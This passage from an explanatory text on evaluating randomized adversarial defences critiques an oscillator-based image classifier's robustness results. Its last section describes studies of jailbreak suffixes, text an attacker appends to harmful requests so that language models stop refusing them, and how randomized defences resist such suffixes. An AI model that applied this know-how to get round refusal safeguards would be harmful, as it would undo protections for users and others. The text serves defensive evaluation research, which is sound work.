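Both the random draws and the choice of images make these figures uncertain. Repeating the test on the same images measures only the uncertainty from the random draws. When accuracy is near 50%, the choice of images gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points for 60 images, 4 for 510 and 1 for 10,000. The standard deviation of 1.7 points in the 60-image test above covers only variation between trials, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about DiffPure's accuracy on new images. Testing two rules on the same images gives a more precise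 estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because an unusually hard set of images affects both.

### A worked case: Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), a method that uses a network of artificial oscillators that synchronize with one another. The oscillators start in random states, so the network can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify, without training on adversarial examples.

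On CIFAR-10, OPL was 86.8% accurate on unaltered images and 76.1% accurate under PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and an average of five draws, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. It scored 76.6% in AutoAttack's random mode with 20 draws. The best adversarially trained network that Habibi and colleagues list for context scored 75.3% in AutoAttack's standard mode. OPL needed several hundred times less computation to train than such networks.

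| Check | What the evaluation shows |
|---|---|
| More steps | Accuracy falls from 79.8% at 10 steps to 76.5% at 50 and 76.1% at 100 |
| More draws | No series of tests with increasing numbers of draws |
| Larger budgets | None for per-pixel changes |
| Black-box search | Square Attack leaves 81.8%, so it is weaker than the white-box attacks, as it should be |
| Examples made on another network | These leave 70.6%, so they are stronger than the white-box attacks |
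| Randomness switched off | A similar deterministic version scores 76.8% |
| Repeated queries and votes | No figures |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 0.8 points over five trained networks |

The evaluation is more thorough than those of the early random defences, but the images made by attacking another network undermine its main result. Habibi and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested OPL on the altered images. A white-box attacker could do the same, so OPL's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 70.6%. The attack made without knowledge of OPL was more effective than the one made with full knowledge of it, which is one of the five warning signs. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce the accuracy further. Even 70.6% would put OPL behind the best adversarially trained networks, though it would still be remarkable for so little training.

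The nearly flat accuracy between 50 and 100 steps is not very reassuring either, because the attack on random transformations needed over 1,000 steps. The main score also comes from the AutoAttack mode that barely affected the tuned transformations.

The deterministic version of OPL is the easiest to test further, because researchers could attack it without averaging over random draws. Its training settings differ slightly from those of the random version, but its similar score suggests that randomness contributes little to OPL's measured robustness. Researchers could attack it with AutoAttack's full standard mode and use adversarial examples from other networks as starting points. If its accuracy did not fall much under these attacks, the evidence that the oscillators provide robustness would be much stronger, and there would be little reason to keep the random starting states.

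Two training runs with identical listed settings scored 75.9% and 30.1% under attack. The difference could come from a misprint or from training that sometimes fails. Five other runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Random defences for language models

The same difficulty has appeared in tests of language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested defences against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to stop the model refusing it. They used 50 requests and three models, and measured the share of responses that a word-matching check classed as refusals. With four deterministic defences, the share was 0% in all cases except one, which had 2%. With three defences that randomly change or hide parts of the prompt, the share was between 62% and 88%.

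Chen and colleagues attribute the random defences' high robustness figures to randomness obstructing the attack's search, and do not conclude that these defences are better. They expected the true robustness to be low because the attacker could add 20 tokens (words or parts of words), enough to change what a request appears to mean. The history of random image transformations makes their explanation plausible, but they did not find a stronger attack that confirms it.

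They therefore also calculated certificates. For one randomized safety filter based on Llama-3-8B, the guarantee covers an average of 6.4 changed tokens in the added text. It is still unknown how the filter would perform against a well-designed attack that uses all 20 tokens.
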